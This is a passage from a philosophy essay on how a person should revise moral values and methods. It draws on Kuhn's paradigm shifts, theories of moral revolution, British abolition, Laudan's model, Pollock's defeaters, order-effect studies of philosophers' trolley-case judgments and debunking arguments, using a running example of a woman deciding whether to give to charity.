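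The same evidence can therefore have different implications on different views of moral truth. Suppose Ana learns that she would have reached the opposite verdict about Ben if she had considered the cases in another order. For a realist, one of the two verdicts must be false. A constructivist would ask whether the right procedure allows order to matter. An idealising subjectivist may have to say that reflection could lead to either verdict and that neither is a mistake. A person who divides her credence among these views should still trust her verdict less as a guide to moral truth, but she should also give some credence to the possibility that there is no single answer.

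Ana can call some revisions improvements on any of these views. If she refused to give because she wrongly believed the charity was a fraud, learning the truth removes a mistake whether her duty depends on moral facts, a procedure or her own attitudes. Changes in her values are harder to judge, because the reader of the egoist novel also feels that she has improved. Ana can ask whether she would have accepted the process that changed her before she knew where it would lead. She would probably have agreed to read the research on vividness, but not to be hit on the head. A bad process can also pass this test if she was already a poor judge of processes. But the test requires more than approval afterwards, and she can apply it without first deciding what moral truth is.

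## Whether moral change resembles a scientific paradigm shift

Some people could not have approved in advance of the process that changed their morals, because it also changed what they regarded as a good reason. John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", had captained an English slave ship. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he was deeply religious and had no moral scruples about the trade. He looked back on it with horror only later in life, once abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously. Over the next century or so, opposition to slavery spread across the world.

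Several philosophers have compared some moral changes to scientific revolutions. Thomas Kuhn argued that in these revolutions, scientists replace some of their standards of argument along with their theories. If moral change works the same way, people can't always revise their values before their methods, because in the largest changes they revise both together.

### Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions

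In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that scientists usually work within a paradigm. One reader counted at least 21 senses in which he used the word, and he later settled on two. In the broad sense, a paradigm is everything that a scientific community shares, including theories, standards and a view of which problems matter. In the narrow sense, it is an exemplar, a solved problem that students learn and imitate when they face new ones.

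For more than a thousand years, most astronomers in Europe and the Islamic world followed Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre of the universe. Mars usually drifts eastwards against the stars, but every two years or so it appears to turn back for several weeks. Ptolemy explained this by supposing that Mars moves around a small circle, or epicycle, whose centre moves around the Earth. Kuhn called solutions like this one exemplars. An astronomer whose predictions for Jupiter went wrong would adjust the circles, and if that failed, colleagues would doubt the astronomer's skill before they doubted Ptolemy. Kuhn called this kind of puzzle-solving normal science.

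Kuhn used the word "anomalies" for results that resist every attempt to fit them into the paradigm. If enough pile up, there may be a crisis, in which scientists lose confidence in the paradigm and start to take rivals seriously. In 1543 Nicolaus Copernicus put the sun, rather than the Earth, at the centre. On his theory, Mars seems to turn back because the Earth is overtaking it. Johannes Kepler and Galileo supplied much of the evidence for a sun-centred system over the following century.

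Kuhn thought that successive paradigms are incommensurable, meaning that they share no common standard for comparing them. One reason is that words change their meaning. *Moral Revolution, Moral Reform and Moral Drift* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2020) gives the example of "planet", which in the old astronomy meant a star that wandered among the fixed stars and in Copernican astronomy meant a body that, like the Earth, orbits the sun. The two sides also disagreed about what a theory of the heavens had to do. Critics of Copernicus expected it to fit the accepted physics, in which heavy things fall towards the centre of the universe, and his theory did not.

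However, Philosophical Disquisitions argues that rival paradigms can be judged by their accuracy and simplicity. In a 1977 essay, Kuhn agreed that scientists share such criteria but pointed out that they can apply them differently and disagree about how much each one matters. Copernicus's predictions were not clearly better than Ptolemy's, so somebody in 1543 who cared mostly about accuracy had little reason to adopt the Copernican system. Similarly, Ana's choice between two systems of belief depended on how much weight she gave to systematicity relative to faithfulness.

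### Drift, reform and revolution

Klenk, O'Neill and colleagues write in *Recent Work on Moral Revolutions* that Kathryn Parsons pioneered the comparison between Kuhn's scientific revolutions and moral ones in 1974, and that Robert Baker has since made the most extensive use of it. In *The Structure of Moral Revolutions* (2019), Baker treats morality as the set of standards that a community's members internalise and use to praise and criticise one another. For him, a moral paradigm is the framework of those standards and the way of seeing conduct that goes with it.

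Baker distinguishes three kinds of moral change. In moral drift, outside forces change a community's morality without anybody intending it. In moral reform, dissidents deliberately change some rules or their effects but leave the underlying paradigm alone. In a moral revolution, dissidents set out to replace the paradigm.

Baker illustrates reform and drift with the stigma against children of unmarried parents. In Britain, campaigners presented these children as innocent victims and won them legal protection without challenging the belief that unmarried women should be chaste, so he counts this as reform. In the United States, the stigma faded as divorce and contraception became common, which he counts as drift. He calls the gay rights movement a revolution because it set out to change how people saw homosexuality itself.

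In a review of Baker's *The Structure of Moral Revolutions*, McCullough describes how Baker thinks dissidents succeed. They notice an anomaly, which in ethics is a kind of character or behaviour that the accepted morality struggles to accommodate. They spread a new way of thinking about it, legislators and institutions build it into their rules, most people come to accept it, and the old vocabulary falls out of use. In one of Baker's case studies, nineteenth-century Americans had tolerated abortion before quickening, when a woman first feels the fetus move. Doctors then campaigned for the view that the fetus develops continuously as an independent human being, and abortion at any stage came to count as homicide. People who disagree about abortion will disagree about whether this was progress. Baker does not use "revolution" as praise, since he even counts the medical ethics of the Nazis as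 one.

Baker's categories combine two questions: whether anyone intended the change and how deep it went. Drift can go as deep as revolution. Baker thinks the American drift was at first more radical than the British reform, because the ideal of female chastity itself was fading. Only depth matters for deciding whether people have changed their values or their methods, and Baker leaves depth vague. Philosophical Disquisitions points out that many gay activists said they were born that way, appealing to the same ideal of naturalness as their opponents. Others appealed to personal freedom, which was already a popular value. Either group could count as reformers who applied an accepted paradigm to a new case.

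### What people take for granted in moral argument

Pleasants (2018), in an article also called *The Structure of Moral Revolutions*, gives a clearer idea of what a deep moral change would alter. He draws on Kuhn and on Wittgenstein, who compared certainties to the hardened bed of a river. His central concept is moral certainty, a belief that people rely on in moral argument without feeling any need to defend it. One example might be that it is wrong to kill a passer-by for his wallet. If somebody asked for proof of this, we would wonder whether they understood the word "wrong", or whether something had gone badly wrong with them. Even hearing someone affirm such a belief can be disturbing. Bernard Williams imagined a man who, while discussing how to deal with a business rival, remarks that of course they could have the rival killed but should rule that out from the start.

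People learn these certainties by example, much as science students learn from exemplars. They can then recognise a new wrong because its victims seem the same kind as people who already count and the treatment resembles something they already know to be wrong. Pleasants calls moral argument within this shared background "normal morality". In a moral revolution the background changes, as it did when many people were certain that skin colour or sex made it acceptable to treat someone as an inferior and their grandchildren became just as certain that it did not.

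Manhire objects to a common use of Wittgenstein, in which philosophers consider a sentence like "Murder is wrong" apart from any occasion for saying it and treat it as showing the structure of moral thought. The objection is fair, since people rarely say such things and it is not obvious what they would mean by them. But the idea of moral certainty does not depend on a list of such sentences. We can see what people take for granted from what they never consider doing and which questions shock them.

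### How people on two sides of a revolution disagree

Robert Fogelin introduced the term "deep disagreement" for disputes that people cannot settle by argument because they share too few of the beliefs and methods that argument depends on. In *Deep moral disagreements and defective contexts*, Björkholm (2025) gives disputes about abortion and the duty to get vaccinated as likely examples. Each attempt to resolve them only uncovers another disagreement, and Björkholm argues that such disputes can obstruct moral progress when they become widespread.

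Lane (2024) argues in *Deep disagreement across moral revolutions*, published in *Synthese*, that people before and after a moral revolution disagree deeply. Judging by its own standards, each side should reject the other's arguments. This is a problem for anyone who thinks abolition was progress, because abolition may look like progress only by standards that arose with it.

Lane follows Kuhn in distinguishing three kinds of incommensurability. The perceptual kind concerns what people see as mattering. Someone today who watched a man whip a slave would see that this was wrong without having to work it out from a principle. They might find it hard to believe that others had looked at the same thing and felt nothing. Lane thinks this is why writers so often call opponents of moral change "blind" or "deaf".

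Conceptual incommensurability arises because people understand moral words in relation to one another, so a change in some affects the rest. Lane's best example comes from Ian Hacking, who studied how "child abuse" became a category in the later twentieth century. People now apply the category to events from before it existed. The explorer Alexander Mackenzie married a 14-year-old girl when he was 48. This was acceptable by the conventions of his time, but many people today would call it child abuse.

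Practical incommensurability is a difference in what people do and in how they judge its success. An argument that a new practice succeeds will not persuade people who judge success differently.

### What changed during British abolition

The end of British slavery is a good test because it took a long time and historians know a lot about it. John Newton gave up the slave trade in 1754 after a seizure, according to Seattle Pacific University (2015), and published his pamphlet about it in 1788. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and passed an Act in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Brown attributes the campaign's start in the late 1780s to the American Revolution and its aftermath, which created a new political and moral climate.

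Some of the change was in people's factual beliefs. Defenders of the slave trade claimed that captives travelled in tolerable comfort and that the voyages trained sailors for the navy. The abolitionist Thomas Clarkson and his allies collected testimony about chains and disease below deck. Clarkson also used crew lists to show that the trade killed many British sailors. Even a politician who cared nothing for Africans could see those deaths as a reason to oppose the trade without changing his moral standards.

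People also changed their minds about who counts. The abolition campaign's seal showed a kneeling man in chains and the words "Am I not a man and a brother?" Some of its audience had to learn that Africans were people whose interests mattered at all. Others, probably including John Newton, had never doubted that Africans had souls, but had not let their suffering outweigh trade and property. Both groups revised an object-level moral value.

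A change in the limits of responsibility is harder to classify. In 1985 the historian Thomas Haskell asked why people who knew that slaves suffered, and who pitied them, had done nothing for so long. *Philosophers, Historians, and Suffering Strangers* (Flynn, 2017) compares Haskell's answer with Singer's pond argument. Haskell points out that any of his readers could sell a car, fly to a famine and save a stranger from starving. Hardly anyone does this or feels guilty about not doing it.

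Haskell lists four conditions that people must meet before they will go to a stranger's aid. They must accept that they ought to help strangers. They must see their own failure to act as one of the causes of the suffering. They must see how something they could do would lead, step by step, to the stranger's relief. And they must find this way of helping so ordinary and easy that not using it would seem like a choice. Haskell thinks that trade and contracts accustomed people in the eighteenth century to the distant effects of their actions, and that Quakers then supplied new ways to act, such as mass petitions and boycotts. Only then did people come to see slavery as something they ought to stop rather than as a sad fact about the world.

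If Haskell is right, a person's sense of responsibility can grow while her moral principles stay the same. Ana meets all his conditions except perhaps the last. She knows from the charity's letter exactly what to do, but keeping the money still seems normal. Haskell believed that such conventions can change. He wrote that if we could save a life by pressing a button, "we would be monsters not to do so", which is close to Ana's verdict about the child on the screen.

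The historian David Brion Davis objected that Haskell's starving stranger is irrelevant to slavery, because the example assumes that nobody has caused the suffering. British people contributed to slavery by buying the sugar that slaves produced. Flynn agrees that Haskell overlooked this and notes that the stranger example also fits badly with Haskell's main example, the Quaker John Woolman. Woolman wrote that joining in an injury to people thousands of miles away is in substance the same as joining in an injury to one's neighbours. He was writing about harming distant people, not failing to rescue them, so Ana could agree with him completely and still keep her money.

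Finally, the standards of argument changed, including whose testimony counted. Courts in the British West Indies generally refused to hear enslaved people's evidence against white people, while readers in Britain bought edition after edition of the autobiography of Olaudah Equiano, a former slave. The standard for judging whether emancipation had worked also changed. Many freed people in Jamaica preferred farming their own plots to working on plantations, and sugar exports fell. Measured by sugar exports, emancipation failed there. Elizabeth Anderson, whose work Lane cites, describes how the ideal of civilisation changed so that workers were seen as people who should enjoy its benefits, not only as instruments for producing them. By that standard, a family's choice to leave the plantation might count in favour of emancipation.

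This last change looks most like a paradigm shift, because the two sides could agree on the sugar figures and still draw opposite conclusions. But the new standard of success was not a separate revolution in method, because it followed from the view that workers' interests matter. Anyone who had come to accept that view already had a reason to adopt the standard.

### Whether a revolution can be rational and progressive

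Lane accepts that people on each side of a revolution may be unable to state reasons that the other side would recognise, but he denies that this makes both sides equally right. People have needs and interests, so arguments are not their only reason to change. They can find that life goes better under a new practice even if they lack the words to justify it. Their practices also form a patchwork, and some may be in tension with others. Failing to persuade someone shows only that the attempt failed, since the other person may be unwilling to learn.

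In the case of slavery, the point about needs is weaker than it seems. Enslaved people had every reason to want a new morality, but the old one served slaveholders' interests well. We can say that life went better after abolition only if we count everyone's life, and whether to do that was part of the dispute. The point about patchwork is stronger. Slaveholders went to churches that taught the Golden Rule, and many were proud of English liberty. Their critics could use these beliefs against them without waiting for a new paradigm.

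Lane answers the charge of irrationality with Kuhn's comparison between accepting a paradigm and learning a language. At some point learners stop translating and start to speak, without ever choosing to. Lane thinks moral revolutions are similar. People come to see something because others teach them to, and this is neither rational nor irrational. If it is sometimes fine to hold a commitment without being able to justify it, it must sometimes be fine to acquire one that way.

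That seems true, but people also learned to believe in slavery from their teachers, and Lane's argument gives us no way to tell good teaching from indoctrination. Lane may also concede too much, since abolitionists offered many reasons that their opponents could understand. Klenk and colleagues report that the writers they surveyed agree that moral revolutions never happen through cogent argument alone, and *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (2024) concludes that we have no idea whether moral reasoning causes moral progress. Both claims are about causes, and an argument against slavery could be good even if most people changed their minds because their friends did.

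Lane says we use the idea of progress for two purposes. One is to work out how to improve things, which requires us to explain why an earlier change was an improvement. The other is to honour and protect what earlier generations achieved, and for that we may describe the past in our own terms, even if the people we condemn could not have understood them. This explains why it makes sense to celebrate abolition, but it does not establish that abolition deserves celebrating, since the winners of a pro-slavery revolution could celebrate their victory in the same way.

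Anderson (2023) offers a more promising answer in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*. She proposes that we judge a moral change by the process that produced it, because comparing the result with our own morals would beg the question. If a society changed its norms by learning or discovery, we have reason to think the result is progress. Societies can do this by reducing bias and by what she calls experiments in living, in which people test a moral principle by living by it. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) applies the idea to emancipation in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States. She argues that people are more likely to correct their biases when everyone affected can help set up and interpret the experiments.

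Anderson's test need not beg the question as well, because there is a reason to hear enslaved people that does not assume they count. They knew what slavery was like, and the planters who said it was mild were making money from it. Anyone who wanted an accurate picture, for whatever purpose, had grounds to trust the planters less. Knowing how much people suffer does not by itself prove that their suffering matters, so the test can't settle everything, but it gives someone inside the old paradigm a reason to change how they collect evidence.

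### Ordinary people, old concepts and individual minds

Scientists belong to small professions whose standards an outsider can learn from textbooks and journals. Kuhn thought that about a hundred people might share a paradigm, and sometimes far fewer. Morality has no such profession, and David Palmer and Morton Schagrin argued in 1978 that Kuhn's account therefore does not carry over to moral change. They found no equivalent in ethics of a paradigm that meets an anomaly, enters a crisis and is replaced by another.

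As Klenk and colleagues explain, Palmer and Schagrin expected moral paradigms to consist of research aims and assumptions shared by professional ethicists. Pleasants answers that moral paradigms are instead found in the everyday practice of ordinary people, who agree about enough to have a normal morality. Klenk and colleagues reply that the extent of moral disagreement is still in dispute, and that nobody has said how much agreement a normal morality requires.

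Pleasants can keep the idea of a shared background, but the difference in membership still matters. A chemist who rejects the basic assumptions of chemistry soon stops being a chemist, whereas Woolman rejected some of colonial society's moral assumptions and remained a member of it, along with slaveholders who read the same Bible. Quakers did have formal membership and could expel people, and they acted sooner than society as a whole. Their yearly meeting in Philadelphia forbade members to own slaves in 1776. In an open society, supporters of old and new views can argue for generations, drawing on many shared beliefs, so complete incommensurability is less likely than between two closed groups of specialists.

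Michele Moody-Adams thinks moral progress consists in understanding the concepts we already have more deeply. Concepts such as justice and compassion have what she calls semantic depth, meaning there is more to them than people have grasped. She argues that a community can absorb a moral insight only if someone expresses it in familiar terms. Since nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, she concludes that moral progress cannot require fundamentally new concepts.

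Lane replies that if people understand moral concepts only as parts of a network, a revolution can change the whole network, so that even a familiar word like "justice" no longer means the same thing. He compares deepening to a vertical movement and this kind of change to a lateral one. But the fact that concepts depend on one another does not show which movement has taken place. If every change in the network altered what people mean, even small reforms would be lateral, and Lane thinks they aren't.

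Abolition mostly supports Moody-Adams. Woolman had to answer the objection that the Golden Rule does not extend to strangers. Slaveholders may have thought he misread the rule, but they knew which rule he meant. "Child abuse" supports Lane better, because it grouped acts that people had not thought of as one kind of wrong. Even so, those who introduced the term could explain it by comparing new cases with cruelties everyone already recognised. People do seem to acquire new moral concepts, and to learn them with the help of old ones.

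Most writers on moral revolutions describe societies, not individuals like Ana. For Pleasants and Lane, moral knowledge is a collective achievement, and a private paradigm would make little sense. But a few philosophers have extended the idea to individuals. Walden, whose open-ended account of reflective equilibrium Ana considered earlier, argued in 2015 that a person's moral framework includes standards of coherence, rules of inference and a stock of concepts. On his view, a change of mind is more revolutionary the more of this framework it affects, so revolutions differ from other changes only in degree. Liberti, in *On Radical Moral Change*, defines a moral paradigm shift in one person as a radical change that affects her core values, that she experiences as abrupt, and that happens to her without her pursuing it.

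Newton's change affected his core values, but it doesn't easily fit the rest of Liberti's definition. Thirty-four years passed between his last involvement in the trade and his pamphlet, and a movement was forming around him in the later years. His history suggests a way to connect change in individuals with change in groups. Individuals don't each build a paradigm, but they can move between groups that take different things for granted, and during the move they may be able to understand both points of view. Ana was in that position when she spent a month in the country where the charity works.

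Ana also has to consider moral revolutions that have not happened yet. People may one day find her freedom to keep the money as strange as she finds Newton's easy conscience. Danaher and Hopster (2022) identify eight ways the prospect of future moral revolutions might matter to our present outlook, without defending any of them. The prospect gives Ana some reason to be less sure of the moral beliefs she takes for granted, but she can't infer from it which ones people will later reject.

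### Laudan's alternative

Larry Laudan, a philosopher of science, thought Kuhn made scientific change look too much like conversion by tying everything in a paradigm together. In *Science and Values* (1984), he separated theories, methods and aims. Scientists use methods to choose between theories, and aims to choose between methods. But theories can also show that a method is unreliable or that an aim is unattainable. None of the three always takes priority, and scientists can revise any of them while holding others fixed.

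Medical trials are one of his examples. Doctors used to test a drug by giving it to patients and seeing whether they got better. Researchers then learned that patients often improve just because they expect to, so they began giving some patients a dummy pill without telling them. Later they found that doctors' expectations can influence the results too, so they also stopped telling doctors which patients got the dummy pill. The aim was still to find out which drugs work, but what researchers learned about patients and doctors gave them a reason to change their method.

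Laudan's model also lets people criticize aims, by showing that an aim is impossible to achieve or that it conflicts with the work its supporters actually admire. In the eighteenth century, many scientists claimed to accept only what they could infer directly from observation, but they also relied on theories about invisible fluids that nobody could have inferred that way. Some of them eventually gave up the stated ideal and kept the theories.

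Carnap distinguished questions within a framework from the choice of the framework itself. In Laudan's model, nobody has to choose a whole framework at once, and much of British abolition fits this. Clarkson's figures on sailors' deaths changed his readers' factual beliefs, and they could judge the figures by values and methods they already had. Woolman asked people to change a value, and defended the change with a rule they accepted and an ordinary way of comparing cases. Readers who came to trust Equiano over the planters changed a method but kept their aim of finding out what slavery was like. The measure of success for emancipation changed last, after many people had accepted that the workers counted morally.

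Laudan's model is less helpful when people have different aims. Laudan gives no reason to prefer one attainable and consistent aim to another, and a planter who wanted profit and obedience had aims that were attainable and, for him, consistent. Scientists can often avoid choosing between aims because they agree well enough about what they are trying to do, and whether a drug works doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of the trial. Baker suggests that morality has a common aim, to help people cooperate and avoid conflict, and he uses it to condemn the Nazi revolution in medical ethics. But a slave society can be orderly, so we would have to add that the cooperation must be willing or fair. On a constructivist view, where a procedure makes moral claims true, it is even harder to keep the aim fixed while changing the method.

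Kuhn's model describes how a change looks to people afterwards, which Laudan's leaves out. Someone who compares the 1750s with the 1850s will find that facts, values, responsibilities and standards of evidence have all changed, and may be unable to imagine thinking as John Newton once did. That gap can be real even if every step along the way was small. Kuhn's model also better describes changes in what people notice. Nobody argued most Victorians into feeling sick at the thought of a slave ship, and a person who has the right principles but never feels this has arguably missed part of the change.

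Ana's doubts so far have mostly been of Laudan's kind. She has questioned her view of distance while relying on her reactions, and questioned her reactions while relying on psychology. Singer's new line between duty and charity would be a bigger change. If everyone adopted it, calling Ana generous for paying would seem as odd as calling her generous for pulling a child out of a pond. But Singer argued for it with a principle he expected his readers to accept and a case they already agreed about.

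## How to decide what to revise

On Laudan's account, Ana can revise a value while keeping her methods, or a method while keeping her values. When they conflict, she still has to decide which to revise. The kind of evidence she has can help her decide, because some evidence counts against a conclusion and some counts only against the reasons for it.

### Rebutting and undercutting evidence

Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* distinguishes two ways new information can make us withdraw a conclusion we had good reason to accept. Suppose you have seen many swans, all white, and conclude that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, then tells you that some are not. This is rebutting evidence, because it is a reason to think your conclusion is false. Next Simon, whom you consider very reliable, tells you that Herbert is incompetent. You no longer have much reason to believe Herbert, though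 he could still be right by luck. Simon's remark is undercutting evidence, because it counts against inferring from Herbert's testimony that some swans are not white, but not against the claim itself.

Ana gained rebutting evidence against the claim that distance lessens a duty to help when she judged that she must press a button to save a child thousands of miles away. She gained undercutting evidence against her verdict that Ben may keep his money when she read that people find distant victims less vivid. The verdict could still be right, but her feeling about Ben is now a weaker reason to think so. Roughly, rebutting evidence is a reason to revise a value, and undercutting evidence is a reason to revise the method that led to it.

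Pollock points out that rebutting works in both directions. Suppose you are in a windowless room and Jones tells you it is raining. Smith, who is just as reliable, tells you it is not. Each report is evidence against the other, and until you learn more you should believe neither. Ana's verdict about Ben and Singer's principle conflict in the same way. Undercutting works in only one direction. If you learned that Smith had not been outside all day, you could go back to believing Jones. So Ana may be able to settle a conflict by finding a fault in the grounds for one side that the other side does not share, even when collecting more verdicts would not settle it.

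### Order effects among professional philosophers

Order effects are an unusually clear source of undercutting evidence, since no moral theory implies that an act is worse because of what somebody read beforehand. The best-known experiments use trolley cases. In Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless you divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Push, you can save the five only by pushing a man into the boxcar's path. People usually condemn Push whichever case they read first, but they tend to accept Switch if they read it first and condemn it if they read it after Push.

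Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, found that the order of the cases changed professional philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's. The order also seemed to affect the philosophers' principles. At the end of the experiment, the researchers asked about the doctrine of double effect, which many philosophers use to explain why diverting the boxcar is permissible and pushing the man is not. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement of the Famous "Doctrine of the Double Effect"*, reports that among philosophers who read Switch first, 62 per cent endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 per cent of those who read Push first. When the order of a second pair of cases favoured the same response, the gap widened to 70 per cent against 28. He thinks the simplest interpretation is that philosophers are skilled at finding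 principles to justify verdicts they have reached for other reasons.

This would be a problem for Ana, who has been using principles to check her verdicts. If she chose a principle because it fit a verdict, the two will agree even if both are wrong.

In *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman then looked for conditions that would shrink the effect. They compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated Switch and either Push or Drop on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). In Drop, a lever drops the man into the boxcar's path. The researchers randomly assigned half the participants to reflect before answering. These participants had to wait 15 seconds after reading each case and were told to consider arguments on both sides and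 other ways of describing it.

On average, people rated Switch at 3.2 when they read it first and 4.2 when they read it second. The average rating for Push changed much less, from 5.5 to 5.2. The table shows how many people gave their two cases the same rating.

| Group | Switch read first | Switch read second |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who rated Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone who rated Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |
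| Philosophy professors specialising in ethics, either pair | 26% | 56% |
| All other philosophers, either pair | 42% | 52% |

The bigger shift among ethicists may be due to chance. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that reflection, expertise, familiarity with the cases or a previously stable opinion made people less sensitive to order. Wording mattered even more than order. In one scenario, participants chose between saving 200 of 800 people for certain and taking a one-in-four chance of saving all 800. Across this and a similar scenario about a nuclear accident, 32 per cent of philosophers took the gamble when the options described how many people would be saved, compared with 79 per cent when equivalent options described how many would die.

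An earlier finding that the order of cases affected whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect did not replicate. In the later study, 59 per cent endorsed it when they had read Switch first and 62 per cent otherwise. So the evidence that order changes philosophers' principles is mixed, though there is strong evidence that it changes their verdicts.

Philosophical training may reduce some framing effects. Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five such effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. By their strict statistical criterion, philosophers were clearly affected only by whether outcomes were described as people being saved or people dying. Laypeople also responded to whether a question mentioned the five swimmers an act would save or the fisherman it would kill. Horvath and Wiegmann add that nobody can predict by reflection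 alone where philosophers will have an advantage.

The order in which philosophers meet cases might even affect a whole literature. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, Michael Otsuka suggested that philosophers accept one much-discussed variant of the trolley problem because they first met it alongside a case like Switch, and might have rejected it if they had first met it alongside one like Push. Schwitzgebel replied that he and Cushman had taken a preliminary look at published papers and found no strong link between the order of the cases and the author's conclusions.

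So Ana can't assume that an evening of careful thought will protect her from order effects. But order affected some verdicts more than others, and it hardly changed the verdict on Push. Order effects are a reason to distrust the verdicts that change, and she can find out which of hers do by judging her cases again in a different order after she has forgotten her answers.

### Debunking arguments

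In a debunking argument, a philosopher explains where a moral belief came from and claims that people would have held it whether or not it was true. Joshua Greene, a philosopher and psychologist, made such an argument about a pair of cases like Ana's in *From Neural "Is" to Moral "Ought"* (2003). Our ancestors often met people in need face to face, but could not save strangers on other continents. It would be no surprise if only the first kind of case stirred our feelings, even if there were no moral difference between the two.

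Singer made a similar argument about trolleys in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), using Greene's brain-imaging research, in which cases like Push produced more activity in brain areas associated with emotion. For most of human history, people could hurt one another only at close range, so Singer thinks we evolved to recoil from that kind of violence but not from pulling a switch. He doesn't think the difference matters morally.

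Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) has a much wider target. Natural selection has greatly influenced what we value, for instance by making us care for our children. Moral realists have to explain how this influence relates to the independent moral truths they believe in. If the two are unrelated, evolution could have led us to those truths only by an extraordinary coincidence. If they are related, realists seem to have to claim that detecting moral truths helped our ancestors survive. Street thinks a better explanation is that some values simply led people to behave in ways that left them with more descendants. She concludes that realism is false, not that our values are worthless. But a realist who accepted the rest of her argument would have to doubt nearly all our values.

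Critics worry that more limited debunking arguments have the same result. Guy Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, points out that evolution presumably also explains why we think pain is bad, a belief Singer needs as much as his opponents do. If an evolutionary origin is enough to discredit Ana's feeling about distance, it also discredits her reasons for caring about the child in the pond. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer replied in 2012 that the principle that everyone's good matters equally is an exception. It is hard to explain as an aid to survival, because people who followed it would help strangers at the expense of their relatives. However, the lack of an evolutionary explanation is not itself a reason to accept the principle, which is also of little use without some belief about what is good for people.

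Another difficulty, which Selim Berker raised in 2009, is that Greene's explanation discredits the verdict on Push only if physical closeness makes no moral difference, and we can't learn that from a brain scan. A commenter on Horvath and Wiegmann's post made the related point that acts people describe as saving someone are usually better than acts they describe as killing someone. Responding to the wording may therefore be a sensible habit that goes wrong in unusual cases.

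Evidence that something influenced a moral judgment undercuts that judgment most when both sides already agree that the influence is irrelevant. They would easily agree that reading order is irrelevant. It is less clear that vividness is, because Kamm thinks morality allows us to act from a point of view in which close things loom larger.

### Six tests

The following six tests are one way to combine these considerations, though each can mislead. Most of the tests have a source, but no single author proposed the whole list.

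Ana can start by asking whether the same problem recurs across unrelated questions. If her verdicts about charity, punishment and promises all change with how vividly someone tells the story, she probably has one faulty way of reaching verdicts rather than three faulty values. Similarly, a learner in the hierarchical models can become confident about bags in general while staying unsure about each bag. But one false value can also cause errors on many questions. A man who thinks women's interests count for less will go wrong about voting, property and medicine, although his way of weighing interests may be fine once he counts women's equally.

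Another test, based on Pollock's distinction, is whether new evidence rebuts a belief or undercuts it. The test misleads people who are wrong about what their belief is based on. Suppose Ana excuses Ben because thousands of other people received the same letter, not because the distant child seems less vivid to her. The research on vividness would then undercut a reason she never relied on. Scott Sturgeon has argued that evidence undercuts a belief only in combination with beliefs about what that belief is based on. Casullo (2018), in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*, rejects this. But even if Casullo is right, anyone who deliberately applies the test needs to know what their belief is based on, and people often cannot say where their moral intuitions come from.

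A new method should also do well on cases that nobody disputes, just as doctors try a diagnostic test on patients whose condition they already know. The closest discussion in ethics is a debate about reflective equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniels worried that a principle might fit a person's verdicts only by accident, and wanted to check it against independent theories, while DePaul thought one could simply check it against more cases. Ana can check methods against cases too. If ignoring her reactions left her unable to condemn torture for fun, she would have a strong reason to reject that policy. But a case may be undisputed because everyone shares a mistake, and many slaveholders would have counted their right to own slaves among the undisputed cases.

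Quine's account of belief and Gilbert Harman's advice to make small changes suggest asking how many other beliefs each possible revision would require us to change. This test usually favours changing a value over changing a method, but it misleads when mistaken beliefs support one another. A slaveholder who turned against slavery might also have to change his mind about property, race, the law and his own father. The size of that change gave him reason to think carefully, but it was not evidence that slavery was right.

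Rawls required that people making considered judgements should not stand to gain or lose by them. By extension, Ana can ask whether she would accept a new method if it went against her interests. She should be suspicious if she begins to distrust her reactions just when they start to conflict with those interests. But a willingness to sacrifice one's interests for a principle is little evidence that the principle is right. *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) discusses Heinrich Himmler, who directed the murder of millions of Jews. Himmler told his physician that this would be a great burden for him, and he suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions that the physician put down to inner conflict. He still kept to his monstrous principles. Conversely, enslaved people who believed that slavery was wrong were right, even though they had everything to gain from that view.

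Finally, Ana can ask whether she could undo an error. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) showed that when better information may arrive later, it is worth giving something up to avoid an irreversible step, such as developing a wilderness. Whether Ana could undo an error affects how sure she should be before she acts, though it does not show where her mistake is. Changes of method can be hard to undo. Once she stops counting her reactions as evidence, she may stop noticing the ones that would have changed her mind back. People can misapply this test by forgetting that waiting can be irreversible too. If Ana sets the letter aside until she has finished thinking, the child may die in the meantime.

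### Ana's verdict about Ben

Suppose Ana finds that she has wanted harsher punishments for crimes when she had seen photographs of the victims. Then the same problem occurs outside charity. The research on vividness undercuts her verdict about Ben, and the button case rebuts the claim about distance that would have supported that verdict.

If she stopped trusting all her reactions to single cases, she would lose her verdict about the pond and much of what she believes about her friends. She could instead adopt a narrower rule and compare two cases only after describing the people in them equally vividly. She would keep her verdict about the pond under this rule, because she would still think she had to save that child if he were harder to see. The rule also costs her money, so self-interest does not explain its appeal to her. If it leads her to give and she is wrong, she can apologise to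 her niece and earn the money again, but she could not undo the mistake of wrongly refusing to give.

So Ana has good reason to make a narrow change of method. But if vividness had made no difference to her other verdicts, and the button had left her unmoved, her belief that distance matters would have been more stable. She should then have tested it against Kamm's and Singer's arguments before trying to explain it away.

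### Huckleberry Finn

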